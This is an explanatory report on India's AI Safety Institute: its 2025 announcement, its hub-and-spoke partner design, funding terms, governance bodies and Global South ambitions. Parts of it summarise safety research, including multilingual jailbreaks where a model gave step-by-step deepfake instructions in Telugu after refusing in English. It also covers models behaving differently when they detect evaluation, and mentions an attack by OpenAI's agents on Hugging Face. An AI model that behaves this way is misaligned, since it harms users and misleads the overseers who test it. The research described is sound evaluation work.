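# The IndiaAI Safety Institute: its announcement, its hub-and-spoke design and its Global South framing

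## What did India announce in January 2025, and why?

On 30 January 2025, the Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a body for AI safety research. It planned a central office that would work through partner universities, companies and research organisations, with a focus on Indian conditions. Ashwini Vaishnaw, who heads the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), announced the institute in Delhi, though most of his announcements that day were about other subjects.

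The official press release, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), begins with computing power. Ten companies had offered to rent out more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI models, and the government would pay up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. Vaishnaw invited startups and researchers to propose foundation models trained on Indian data. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others can build on. Eighteen AI applications, in farming, learning disabilities, climate and disaster management, won a first round of funding.

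India was trying to catch up in AI. According to The Week (2025), the ministry said it had 18,693 chips, about nine times as many as DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model had just unsettled the AI industry. Vaishnaw told reporters that an Indian model could be ready within six months.

The release devotes four sentences to the institute. It says the institute would work with universities, startups, industry and government departments to address AI risks. The institute would do "indigenous" research on Indian datasets, fitted to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. It would have a hub-and-spoke design, in which outside organisations join a central office and take on projects.

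The money and the administrative home come from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million, so about 104 billion rupees). The mission has seven parts, or pillars, which the government set out in Rajya Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to the upper house of parliament:

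- shared computing power
- training and fellowships
- finance for startups
- an innovation centre for Indian models
- a platform for public datasets
- applications for sectors such as health and agriculture
- Safe and Trusted AI, which pays for safety tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks

The institute belongs to the last of these.

### The institutes India had in view

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models for risks and develops the science of such testing, usually without power to regulate. Britain launched the first in November 2023, around the time of its Bletchley Park summit on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Until then, companies had only briefed officials about the dangers of such models. At the summit, the companies present committed to independent testing, according to *The Importance of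 AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). The British institute had tested five models by June 2024.

The Biden administration set up the American institute in the same weeks, after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and NIST (2024) describes its task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. Japan, Singapore and Canada followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network. India was not one of the ten, but it joined a wider ministerial statement there that endorsed the idea of such institutes.

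The original British and American institutes both changed their names soon after India announced its own. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed his the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name fitted its work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On 3 June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that Lutnick was turning the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would make voluntary agreements with developers and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. By November 2026 it had a third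 name, used as the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

India announced its "safety" institute a fortnight before Britain removed the word from the name of its own. The two also differ in focus, since bias across languages and communities is close to the centre of MeitY's proposal but was set aside by the British institute.

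### The argument of 2024

Indian policy on AI regulation had been unsteady before anyone proposed an institute. In April 2023, the government told parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new digital law that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In March 2024, the ministry issued an advisory that required immediate compliance from AI companies and unsettled the industry. People in Indian technology still remembered that advisory when they heard later that year about a new government body for AI.

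Mohanty and Bharadwaj of Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American foreign policy think tank, made an early public case for an AI safety institute in June 2024. India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined the Seoul statement, and they argued that an institute would keep it involved in international discussions, beginning with the next summit in France. They added that an institute could give expertise and institutional backing to the safety tools the IndiaAI Mission was already funding. They also expected companies to support the idea because national testing capacity "could help counteract burdensome regulation".

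By September, Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, had talked to both sides of the debate. He describes supporters who wanted an institute on India's own terms. They thought it could serve as a bridge between North and South and encourage other developing countries to set up their own institutes, so that rich countries would not write the global norms alone. They thought it could also supply skills in testing AI systems that the government did not necessarily have.

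Sceptics in industry and government asked whether an institute would become "yet another bureaucracy for regulation", and whether India was considering one only because the West wanted it to. Several Indian ministries already had their own views on AI rules. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, traces much of this scepticism to a belief that the existing institutes are essentially rule-making bodies.

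That belief was mostly wrong. The British institute had no regulatory powers, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj had pointed out three months earlier, and the American one wrote guidelines. Only the AI Office, which acts as the EU's safety institute, could enforce a law. Still, a body that starts with guidance can acquire other duties, and companies that had just been through the March advisory had some reason to expect that.

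Chaudhuri suggested dropping the foreign template, and perhaps the word "institute" too. He imagined a physical centre at a leading technology university or an incubator, tied to existing communities of developers, where engineers from Kenya or Nauru could work alongside Germans and Americans on uses of AI in farming, water or health. Regulation would stay with the ministries. He also reports that in earlier talks within the Global Partnership on AI, which India chaired, negotiators treated access to computing power as at least as important as safety. This makes it less odd that India included the institute in an announcement about GPUs.

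### The consultation

Abhishek Singh, who ran the IndiaAI Mission, chaired MeitY's consultation meeting on 7 October 2024. The fullest public account is a Hindustan Times report based on six unnamed sources, which Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* summarises. Before the meeting, the ministry sent questions to Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, to the trade bodies Nasscom, Broadband India Forum and BSA, to several of the Indian Institutes of Technology, and to two policy consultancies. The civil society groups in the account are Access Now and the Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit that works with poor communities. The published list may be incomplete, but companies and their associations outnumber civil society groups on it by four to one.

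The foundation reprinted the questions in its reply, Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). MeitY asked:

- what the core objectives should be, and what structure would suit them
- how the institute could develop safety tools for India's "unique challenges"
- who its strategic partners should be
- how to win the support of stakeholders and keep up partnerships at home and abroad
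- what part it should play in global discussions and standards

None of these addresses whether India needs an institute, or whether it should have powers over companies. Officials seem to have already made up their minds on the second point. According to the Hindustan Times sources, they told attendees that the institute would help set standards, frameworks and guidelines without acting as a regulator or stifling innovation.

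It is therefore a stretch to say that the consultation agreed on the non-regulatory design. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) does report an explicit consensus, but from a separate roundtable that the firm hosted after MeitY's. More than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society attended, and they agreed that the institute should not have regulatory powers like those of the EU's AI Office. Ikigai Law advises technology companies and chose the participants, so the roundtable is weak evidence of what India at large wanted, though it is better evidence that the ministry's position suited the people whose cooperation it most needed.

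Officials were less definite when parliament asked about the institute. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked whether the government envisaged the institute as an advisor and not a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, answered neither question. He gave India's place in a Stanford ranking, its share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and a progress report on all seven pillars. On the institute, he offered only a short account of the consultation and the hope that the new body would be "a key pillar in advancing AI governance".

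### Should it have had powers?

One argument for an advisory body is that companies will probably show more to a body that cannot fine them. The British and American institutes could test unreleased models because companies let them. Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon* notes that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft gave the British institute early access under voluntary agreements, and that OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements with the American institute. Some of Ikigai Law's participants also said that a clear division of roles would help the institute become a trusted adviser.

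Some in the ministry also thought existing law was coping. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said at a Microsoft event in late 2024 that current legislation had proved "reasonably effective" against deepfakes in that year's elections. In the same remarks he called safety institutes the "flavour of the day" and said India was trying to establish one to understand the subject better, a modest aim that does not need a statute.

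In January, Vaishnaw said the institute would take a "techno-legal approach". Chaudhuri explains the term by pointing to India's digital public services, where the state wrote privacy protections into the software instead of regulating them separately. On this view, the institute would produce tools for developers to adopt, which is engineering work.

However, an institute that only advises can be ignored. The Digital Empowerment Foundation saw no system in India for catching AI malpractice early, and it wanted products checked before release. Under its proposal, each new AI product would have its own safety committee with at least one outside member, modelled on the complaints committees in Indian workplaces. Nobody could deploy the product without the committee's clearance. The institute would keep a register of qualified outsiders, and civil society groups would make up at least 20% of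 its representatives. This would not make the institute a regulator, since the committees would hold the power to refuse clearance. But the checks would be compulsory, and the January announcement includes no similar requirement.

The argument from access is also weaker for India than for Britain or the United States. The US government is dealing with companies in its own country, and Britain got its agreements while hosting the summit that created the arrangement. An Indian institute would have to ask foreign companies for the same access, with India's very large market as its main inducement. But an institute without powers cannot set conditions for entering that market.

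The institute's effect depends largely on who is supposed to act on its findings. Ikigai Law's participants wanted it to support existing regulators and laws, such as the data protection act. That could work for harms those laws cover. But in January 2025 India had no AI law, and no obvious body to warn about a risk outside every existing regulator's remit, such as a general-purpose model that helps people build weapons. Keeping enforcement out of a new research body was a defensible choice, and the usual one abroad, but the government had not said who would act on risks that no regulator covered.

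### What the announcement left out

The release lists hourly prices for 30 configurations of AI chips but gives no budget for the institute. The only total it gives is 10,372 crore rupees for the whole mission. Britain's institute began with £100 million. The release also doesn't name a head, a number of staff or a start date. Three months earlier, Sahiba (2024), in *India’s AI Safety Institute*, had urged that the institute be "well-funded and staffed with cutting-edge researchers", but the release gives no basis for judging either.

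The institute's legal form is also unclear. MeitY describes it as "incubated by IndiaAI Mission", and a division of the state-run Digital India Corporation carries out that mission. The institute would probably begin as an activity of that division, with no separate legal existence, but the release does not make this clear. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), an article posted on the mission's website the next day, repeated the same sentences and added no details.

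The four sentences also contain no commitment to test AI models before their release, which is what the British institute was founded to do, and no mention of joining the international network. They do not specify whether the institute will advise or regulate, so O'Brien's question from the previous month remained open.

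## How is the hub-and-spoke design meant to work?

The January announcement explained in one sentence that partners would join a central office and take up projects. IndiaAI, the division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, gave more detail in a call for partners published on 9 May 2025. It set a deadline of 9 June for applications and later extended it to 9 July.

The call gives the institute four jobs:

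- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines and best practices for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

IndiaAI does not explain what that preparation would involve. The list also leaves out testing other people's models, although that is one of the areas where partners could offer to help.

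Each partner would do its share of the work through an institute cell, a dedicated team inside its own organisation. IndiaAI calls the cells the institute's "decentralised capacity". The people building the institute's benchmarks and running its tests would mostly be staff of universities, companies or research bodies.

The hub decides what each cell works on. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities, the hub would weigh the partner's expertise, the areas where it offered to help, its detailed proposal for each area, the make-up of its cell, and the institute's own work plan. IndiaAI expects the assignments to change as AI changes, so a partner joins without knowing exactly what the hub will ask of it. By contrast, an applicant for an ordinary research grant proposes a project, which the funder accepts or rejects. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar also runs grants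 of that kind, separately from the partner call. Press Information Bureau's *Five Game-Changing Proposals Selected to Advance Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* (2025) announces five of them.

### Who could join, and on what terms

IndiaAI opened the call to public and private universities, research bodies, companies, startups, trusts and government agencies. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, but several could apply together if they set out who would do what. According to fundsforNGOs, educational institutions needed a working laboratory and relevant publications, and companies had to be at least 51% owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin and could not be subsidiaries of foreign corporations. The ownership rule excluded the Indian arms of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which the ministry had consulted about the institute seven months earlier.

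The most specific conditions come from a news article. Kumar, in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, reports that:

- an expert with more than ten years' experience in AI must lead the cell
- the cell must include at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at MeitY in New Delhi
- the partner must cover at least half of the project's cost from its own resources
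- nobody may spend IndiaAI's money on hardware

IndiaAI's call page leaves such details to a separate guidelines document, so the staffing rules and the 50% share come only from Kumar's article. The hardware rule is better supported, because IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, the official terms for a grant under the same pillar, contains the same ban. It also caps overheads at 5% of the budget and travel at 10%.

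The posting to MeitY may be the most important of these conditions. The government had published no staff numbers for the hub. If 20 organisations became partners, 20 of their technical staff would work at the ministry and might make up most of the hub's technical capacity. They would also be the obvious people to pass instructions to the cells and bring back results.

### A hypothetical case: testing a chatbot in Hindi

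Suppose a state university in Lucknow wants to become a partner. The university, its project and its budget are invented. The rules on money and ownership come mainly from the stress-testing call, because the partner call page does not set them out. Applicants under both calls must follow the terms for "grant-in-aid", the government's name for this kind of funding, so the rules are probably similar but may not be identical.

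The university writes a proposal of up to 20 pages offering to test AI systems. It names a team of three engineers led by a professor with 12 years' experience. Since the university can apply only once, its computer scientists and linguists have to agree on a single bid. For the stress-testing grant, a committee of experts from several disciplines judges the applications and may ask shortlisted applicants to present their work. IndiaAI does not say on its call for partners page who chooses the partners.

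The university succeeds, sets up its cell and sends one engineer to Delhi. The hub then asks the university to find out whether a popular chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in Hindi. The stress-testing call lists a closely related problem, "multilingual/code-mixed inputs", among the things a tool might test. Code-mixing means switching between languages within a sentence, as many Indians do when they type.

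The cell writes 500 requests that the chatbot should refuse, such as requests for help with a fraud. Native speakers translate each one into Hindi, in Devanagari script, and into a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. The cell sends all three versions to the chatbot five times each, because the answers vary, which gives its staff 7,500 answers to judge. If the chatbot refuses 95% of the English requests and 80% of the mixed ones, the cell has found a weakness that an English-only test would have missed.

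Most of the cost is for staff. If the project costs 6 million rupees, the university must provide at least 3 million. Kumar does not report whether salaries the university already pays would count towards its share, which matters a great deal if it has permanent staff.

Computing is cheaper. If the chatbot is available only through its developer's website or programming interface, the university needs no GPUs of its own. If the developer has published the model itself, the university must find computing power to run it, which IndiaAI does not supply to grant-holders under the stress-testing call. The university could still apply to the mission's separate computing scheme, described in a policy brief from the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. High-end chips there cost about 150 rupees an hour, so 2,000 hours would cost about 300,000 rupees.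 A well-published researcher who pays full price automatically gets up to 5,000 hours if chips are available. Requests for a subsidy go to a government committee, which can cut the price by up to 40%, reducing the bill to as little as 180,000 rupees.

Under the stress-testing terms, the university would own whatever it invented, including the test set and any software. Government bodies could obtain a free licence for non-commercial use but would have to negotiate for commercial use. However, IndiaAI can take over ownership "in the interest of Indian sovereignty, without any compensation". The terms do not define that interest. If the university objected, the ministry's top civil servant or the chief executive of IndiaAI would make the final decision, so the funder would settle a dispute about its own powers.

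Under the terms, the university could publish its results without getting the paper approved, but it would have to credit IndiaAI, send a copy, and secure any patents first. This is a useful safeguard when testing products, since neither the hub nor the chatbot's maker could suppress a bad result. However, MeitY could weaken that safeguard by changing the terms during the grant. The terms also contain no procedure for warning the maker or giving it time to fix the weakness before others can learn from the paper how to exploit it.

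### Where the findings would go

In January 2025 it was unclear who would act on the institute's findings. That November, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the ministry's non-binding framework, addressed this by placing the institute alongside two new policy bodies. The guidelines came from a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Its members included Abhishek Singh, who had chaired the consultation on the institute, and Amlan Mohanty, who had argued early on for such an institute while at Carnegie India.

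| Body | Who would sit on it | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Governance Group | Officials from ministries and regulators, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser | Set overall policy, coordinate ministries, look for gaps in the law |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | A small group of specialists in technology, law, administration and security | Brief the Governance Group on new capabilities, risks and foreign policy |
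| AI Safety Institute | A secretariat, with partners if it uses the hub-and-spoke model | Test systems, research risks, draft standards, advise the other two bodies |

In his preface, Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, sums up the institute's role as "technical validation & safety research". But the committee lists ten functions, including drafting standards and testing methods, forecasting AI's effects on privacy and jobs, promoting safety tools, training officials, helping to develop tools for the police, and representing India in the international network of safety institutes. Elsewhere the committee suggests that the institute also do legal work, by writing guidance on how existing laws apply to AI.

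The committee also says the institute should "test and evaluate AI systems for risks", a task missing from both the January announcement and the four-part mandate in May. It does not call for testing before a company releases a model. It classes the institute as an advisory body and leaves enforcement to each sector's regulator.

If a bank had built its customer service on the chatbot in the Lucknow example, the hub would pass the cell's finding to the Governance Group and the Reserve Bank of India, which could apply its existing rules. If people were simply using the chatbot at home, MeitY would be responsible, as the lead ministry for AI. It would have to find a provision in existing law that applied, since the committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. If none applied, the Governance Group could recommend an amendment. The institute would therefore know whom to warn about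 a new kind of risk, but it might be some time before anyone could act on the warning.

Sood's office returned to the subject in a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, released on 23 January 2026 (IANS, *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*). Under the white paper, the institute would be the main body for testing AI and for "ensuring the safety of AI systems deployed across sectors" (quoted in New Kerala, *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety*, 2026). It would build tools against bias, cyberattacks and fake content, and write risk reports and compliance reviews for policymakers.

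The white paper's references to "ensuring" safety and reviewing compliance should not carry much weight, although they sound closer to supervision than anything in the earlier documents. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes its white papers as explanatory documents, not formal policy positions, and the paper gives the institute no legal means of making a company cooperate. The word "deployed" is probably more informative, because it suggests that officials were thinking mainly about products already in use.

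### Is it a good design?

The main argument for the design is that the expertise already exists outside government. India's technical universities have laboratories, AI researchers and students, while a ministry would need years to hire as many people and might not be able to match private salaries. A network can also cover more of the country. Participants in Ikigai Law's roundtable favoured central coordination with spokes for regional reach, and a chatbot's mistakes in Tamil or Assamese are easier to catch in Chennai or Guwahati than in Delhi. The government also pays less, since partners provide their own equipment and half the money.

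These advantages are greatest for work that is easy to divide. Ten cells can write test questions in ten languages with little coordination. But many of the functions in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* cannot be divided this way. A university in Lucknow, for example, cannot represent India abroad or brief the Governance Group on behalf of the whole network. Someone at the centre also has to make the results comparable, because figures for Hindi and Tamil are hard to compare if one cell counts a weak warning as a refusal and the other does not.

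A small hub could therefore become a bottleneck. Soon after the institute was announced, the AI Knowledge Consortium's newsletter *Neural Network* described it as a "virtual hub", which suggests very few permanent staff. Ravindran's committee seems to have seen the problem. It wrote that the institute "can" use a hub-and-spoke model but "should" have a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and training, and it asked for "adequate resources" without naming a sum. The government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) was still describing the hub-and-spoke model in March 2026.

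A bigger secretariat would do less to fix conflicts of interest. Companies may become partners, and fundsforNGOs lists "AI product development" as a focus area alongside testing and evaluation. An Indian company that sells a chatbot could therefore help write the benchmark that buyers use to compare its product with its rivals' products. The ownership rule prevents only foreign developers from doing this. Universities have commercial ties too. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, supported the Centre for Society and Policy's brief on India's AI infrastructure. The centre discloses this, and the support does not make its figures wrong. But a cell with similar funding should not test its sponsor's products, and the call page has no rule on this. The hub could address much of the problem by making partners declare their interests and giving sensitive tests to cells that have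 none.

The cost-sharing rule determines whose knowledge the institute can draw on. A large technical university can probably provide a senior leader, three technical staff and half the budget. A charity that helps villagers who lost welfare payments because of a faulty algorithm probably cannot, even though it may know more about that kind of harm than any laboratory. It could join a university's bid, but the university would then have most of the say. The white paper also proposes a national database of AI incidents to which civil society groups could send reports. This would get their evidence to officials but would not give them a say in what the institute tests.

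The design looks weakest on confidential access. A company that lets an institute test an unreleased model trusts the institute with some of the company's most valuable secrets. In a network, the company would have to trust the hub and every cell that handled the model. Each cell has its own computers and staff, who may leave for a competitor. The call page does not say whether the hub could sign one confidentiality agreement on behalf of all its partners. These concerns don't prevent work on models that are already public, including the Lucknow test. But if a cell can examine a model only after its release, millions of people may already be using the model when the cell finds problems.

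Britain has put its testing in one central institute. A company sharing a model with it deals with a single organisation, which can keep the work on its own systems and set the same rules for all its staff. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the most advanced models may need a "more centralised and proactive approach", partly because many British regulators lack technical expertise. The paper is about regulation, but scarce expertise is also a reason to keep testers together. However, a central institute has to recruit every specialist it needs, and one in Delhi would need speakers of many languages.

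India could combine the two arrangements without abandoning its design. The technical staff whom partners post to MeitY could form a central team there, using secure computers to handle any model that a company shared in confidence. The cells could test public models and write the questions in Indian languages. The central team would need its own budget, strict rules about what its members could tell their home institutions, and companies willing to share their models. The partner call gives companies no particular reason to share them.

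## What do the Indian focus and the Global South framing mean in practice?

In its call for partners, IndiaAI promised tools and standards "contextualised to India's unique challenges" and approaches to AI safety "relevant to the developing world". India could succeed at either without the other. Researchers have published a good deal since 2025 on the technical question of whether India needs its own safety tests. Whether it can shape AI safety for developing countries in general depends on what those countries want from India, and most of the evidence on that comes from diplomacy.

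### Caste bias

Most tests for bias in language models deal with race and gender as Western researchers understand them. They rarely cover caste, the hereditary ranking that still affects marriage and work in much of South Asia.

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked the model to mention the characters' castes. The researchers sorted these castes into the government's legal categories and compared the results with census data. "General" castes, which fall outside the categories that qualify for affirmative action, were heavily overrepresented. In stories about deaths, their share exceeded their share of the population by 57 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 23 in Tamil Nadu, where the gap was smallest.

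Asking the model for "another" or "a different" story had mixed effects. In Rajasthan and Odisha it sometimes overcorrected, while in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu the general castes mostly stayed overrepresented. The model also wrote about more inter-caste marriages than occur in reality, at roughly the rate expected if the bride's and groom's castes were picked at random. It seems to have swapped caste labels without reflecting much of how caste works.

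GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a story about a funeral does little harm by itself. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) covers newer models and comes closer to testing how they judge people. It hints at someone's identity without stating it, then asks a question that the text may not answer. A model that picks the stereotyped answer instead of "unknown" gets a higher bias score. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caste produced the highest average score of any trait, at 0.60. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored much lower, at 0.23 and 0.15. When the text contained the answer, the implicit caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14.

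Caste bias varies between language models, so developers can probably reduce it. But open-weight models had the worst scores, and they are attractive to Indian startups and public bodies that want to run AI on their own computers. This is a good reason for somebody in India to test models for caste bias.

### Do safeguards hold in Indian languages?

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two open-weight models by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. The test covered ten languages, only one of them Indian. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers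 acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

The Indian language was Telugu, which people speak mainly in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana. Canada's institute contributed the language, and one native speaker judged all the answers. Some prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so the reviewer saw questions about pupils at Japanese high schools. One model replied in English to more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts. Many answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question.

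One prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson. Both models refused the English version, but one answered the Telugu version with step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics. The AI model that the institutes used as an automatic judge accepted this answer because of the ethics section. The judge and the human reviewer disagreed on 15% of the Telugu answers, the second-highest rate after Japanese.

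Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) report a more alarming result in *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, which GPT-4o labelled as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

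That figure overstates the problem. A refusal in Tamil and a harmless answer in Bengali count as a disagreement, although neither would hurt anyone. Labelling errors also add up over 12 languages. If a model behaved identically in all of them and the judge was right 90% of the time, all 12 labels would match for only about 28% of prompts.

The share of unsafe answers, 18.7% overall, is easier to interpret. It was close to half for two small open-weight models, Qwen 1.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The share of safe answers varied by more than 17% across languages, but it varied more across models, from 84% for Grok-3 to no more than about a fifth for Qwen. An Indian company worried about safety should probably think about which model it uses before considering which languages its customers speak.

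Both studies support testing in Indian languages, with prompts written by Indians and more than one reviewer for each language, although neither supports the idea that safeguards collapse outside English.

### The benchmark dispute

On 7 October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, told a conference in New Delhi that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that he also said no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India.

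Taken literally, the first remark is wrong if bias counts as a safety problem. A year earlier, *IndiCASA* (Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues, 2025) had presented 2,575 sentences for detecting stereotypes about caste, gender, religion, disability and social class. Four of the five authors work at the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, among them Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. AI models generated candidate sentences, and language experts and social scientists corrected or rejected them. In a typical pair, one sentence places a Dalit family, from a group at the bottom of the caste order, in a cramped hut, and the other places it in a luxurious mansion. The researchers trained a program to tell stereotypes from their opposites and used it to score what language models write. Every model they tested showed some bias, and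 bias about disability was the most persistent.

Vatsa's argument is stronger if "safety" means resistance to dangerous requests. IIT Madras also hosts the evaluation platform that *Indic LLM-Arena* (Khan, 2025) introduced, but it was built to measure how well models perform for Indian users, which is a broader question. *IndicSafe* does test harmful requests in Indian languages, but both its authors work for Oracle in the United States. *BharatBBQ* (2025) has more than 392,000 items in eight languages, but it measures bias and borrows its question format from an American test.

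*Inspect India Evals* (2026) comes closest to what Vatsa wanted. Its six tests include harmful requests in Indian languages, jailbreaks spread over several conversation turns, and questions about Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the instant payment system. It runs on software the British institute built, and two of its tests adapt American ones, so it is not fully independent either. I don't think the borrowed software is a weakness, since common tools make results easier to compare across countries.

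The bigger problem is the published pilot's small size. It put five questions per test to each of five models, so a single answer could change a score by 20 points. All five models refused every direct harmful request, but resistance to the longer jailbreaks ranged from 40% to 80%. The difference between the best and worst models was statistically significant only on the public services test. The paper's abstract reports an overall index score of 80% for each of the two leading models, but its results table reports 83.1% and 76.6%.

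India therefore has benchmarks, but they are mostly about bias, and developers have little reason to run them. Vatsa's remark about use is the more serious criticism. A national institute could update a dataset every year, persuade Google or OpenAI to report a score, and keep part of the data secret so that developers do not train on the answers. A university can publish a dataset but would find these other tasks difficult.

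### What a local focus leaves out

Other institutes spend much of their effort on dangers that have little to do with any one country. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether AI agents might escape their operators' control. A test for caste bias gives no information about these dangers. IndiaAI's mandate does not specifically assign the institute such work, though it includes the undefined task of preparing for "next-generation" systems.

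Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports the usual argument for an Indian focus. Indian industry experts said India should not copy the voluntary safety agreement that President Trump and leading technology companies signed in late September. They wanted a framework that suited India's languages, its scale and an AI industry that mostly builds applications. An Indian institute that repeated British tests of American models would use scarce staff to learn what the British already knew, and British testers are unlikely to check how a chatbot answers a farmer's questions in Odia.

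This division of labour is sensible as long as the other institutes share what they find with India. Advanced AI is still a problem for India, however. The same experts named cyberattacks among the risks they wanted India to tackle, and cyberattacks become more dangerous as models improve. When Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, called for proper guardrails in October 2026, he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He evidently thought the incident mattered to India, although neither the attacker nor the target was Indian.

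Local languages also matter for severe risks, such as hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, warns that safety training can be less effective when users write in less common languages or mix two languages. For example, someone seeking help with a pathogen could try asking in Hindi written in Roman letters.

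*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines another concern, that advanced models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The researchers tell models in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and other Indian languages that they are undergoing a formal safety evaluation. If models recognise tests more easily in English, English-language tests could overstate how safe they are for Indian users.

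Work of this kind would let India contribute to research on severe risks without building an institute like Britain's. But India would need to hire specialists in weapons or hacking, or borrow them from a partner institute abroad, to judge how dangerous the answers were.

### Would Indian work help other developing countries?

Some of the Indian testing work would be useful in other countries. *IndicSafe* includes Bengali, Nepali and Urdu, so the same prompts could be useful in Bangladesh, Nepal and Pakistan. Questions about caste would be of little use in Kenya, but the joint exercise found similar faults in Telugu and in Kiswahili, which is widely spoken in East Africa. In both languages, models produced more invented or meaningless text than in better-resourced languages, and sometimes gave a warning followed by harmful instructions. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as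 much as 31 percentage points. Methods for finding good reviewers, testing mixed languages and checking an AI judge would be easier to reuse elsewhere than the questions.

India's political claim is larger than this technical argument for sharing. In 2024, supporters of an institute had hoped it would be a bridge between the Global North and South, and the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was India's best chance to build one.

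### From Paris to New Delhi

India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would host another summit. IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals* for events leading up to it describes the aim as bridging the "Global AI Divide". "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and access to computing. Ravindran chaired the working group on safety, and Yoichi Iida co-chaired it for Japan.

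The group's main public event was a conclave at IIT Madras in Chennai on 11 December 2025. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) says participants would look at how to set up an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South", with shared datasets, benchmarks and governance resources. A small country without its own institute could take a test from the commons and adapt it to its own language.

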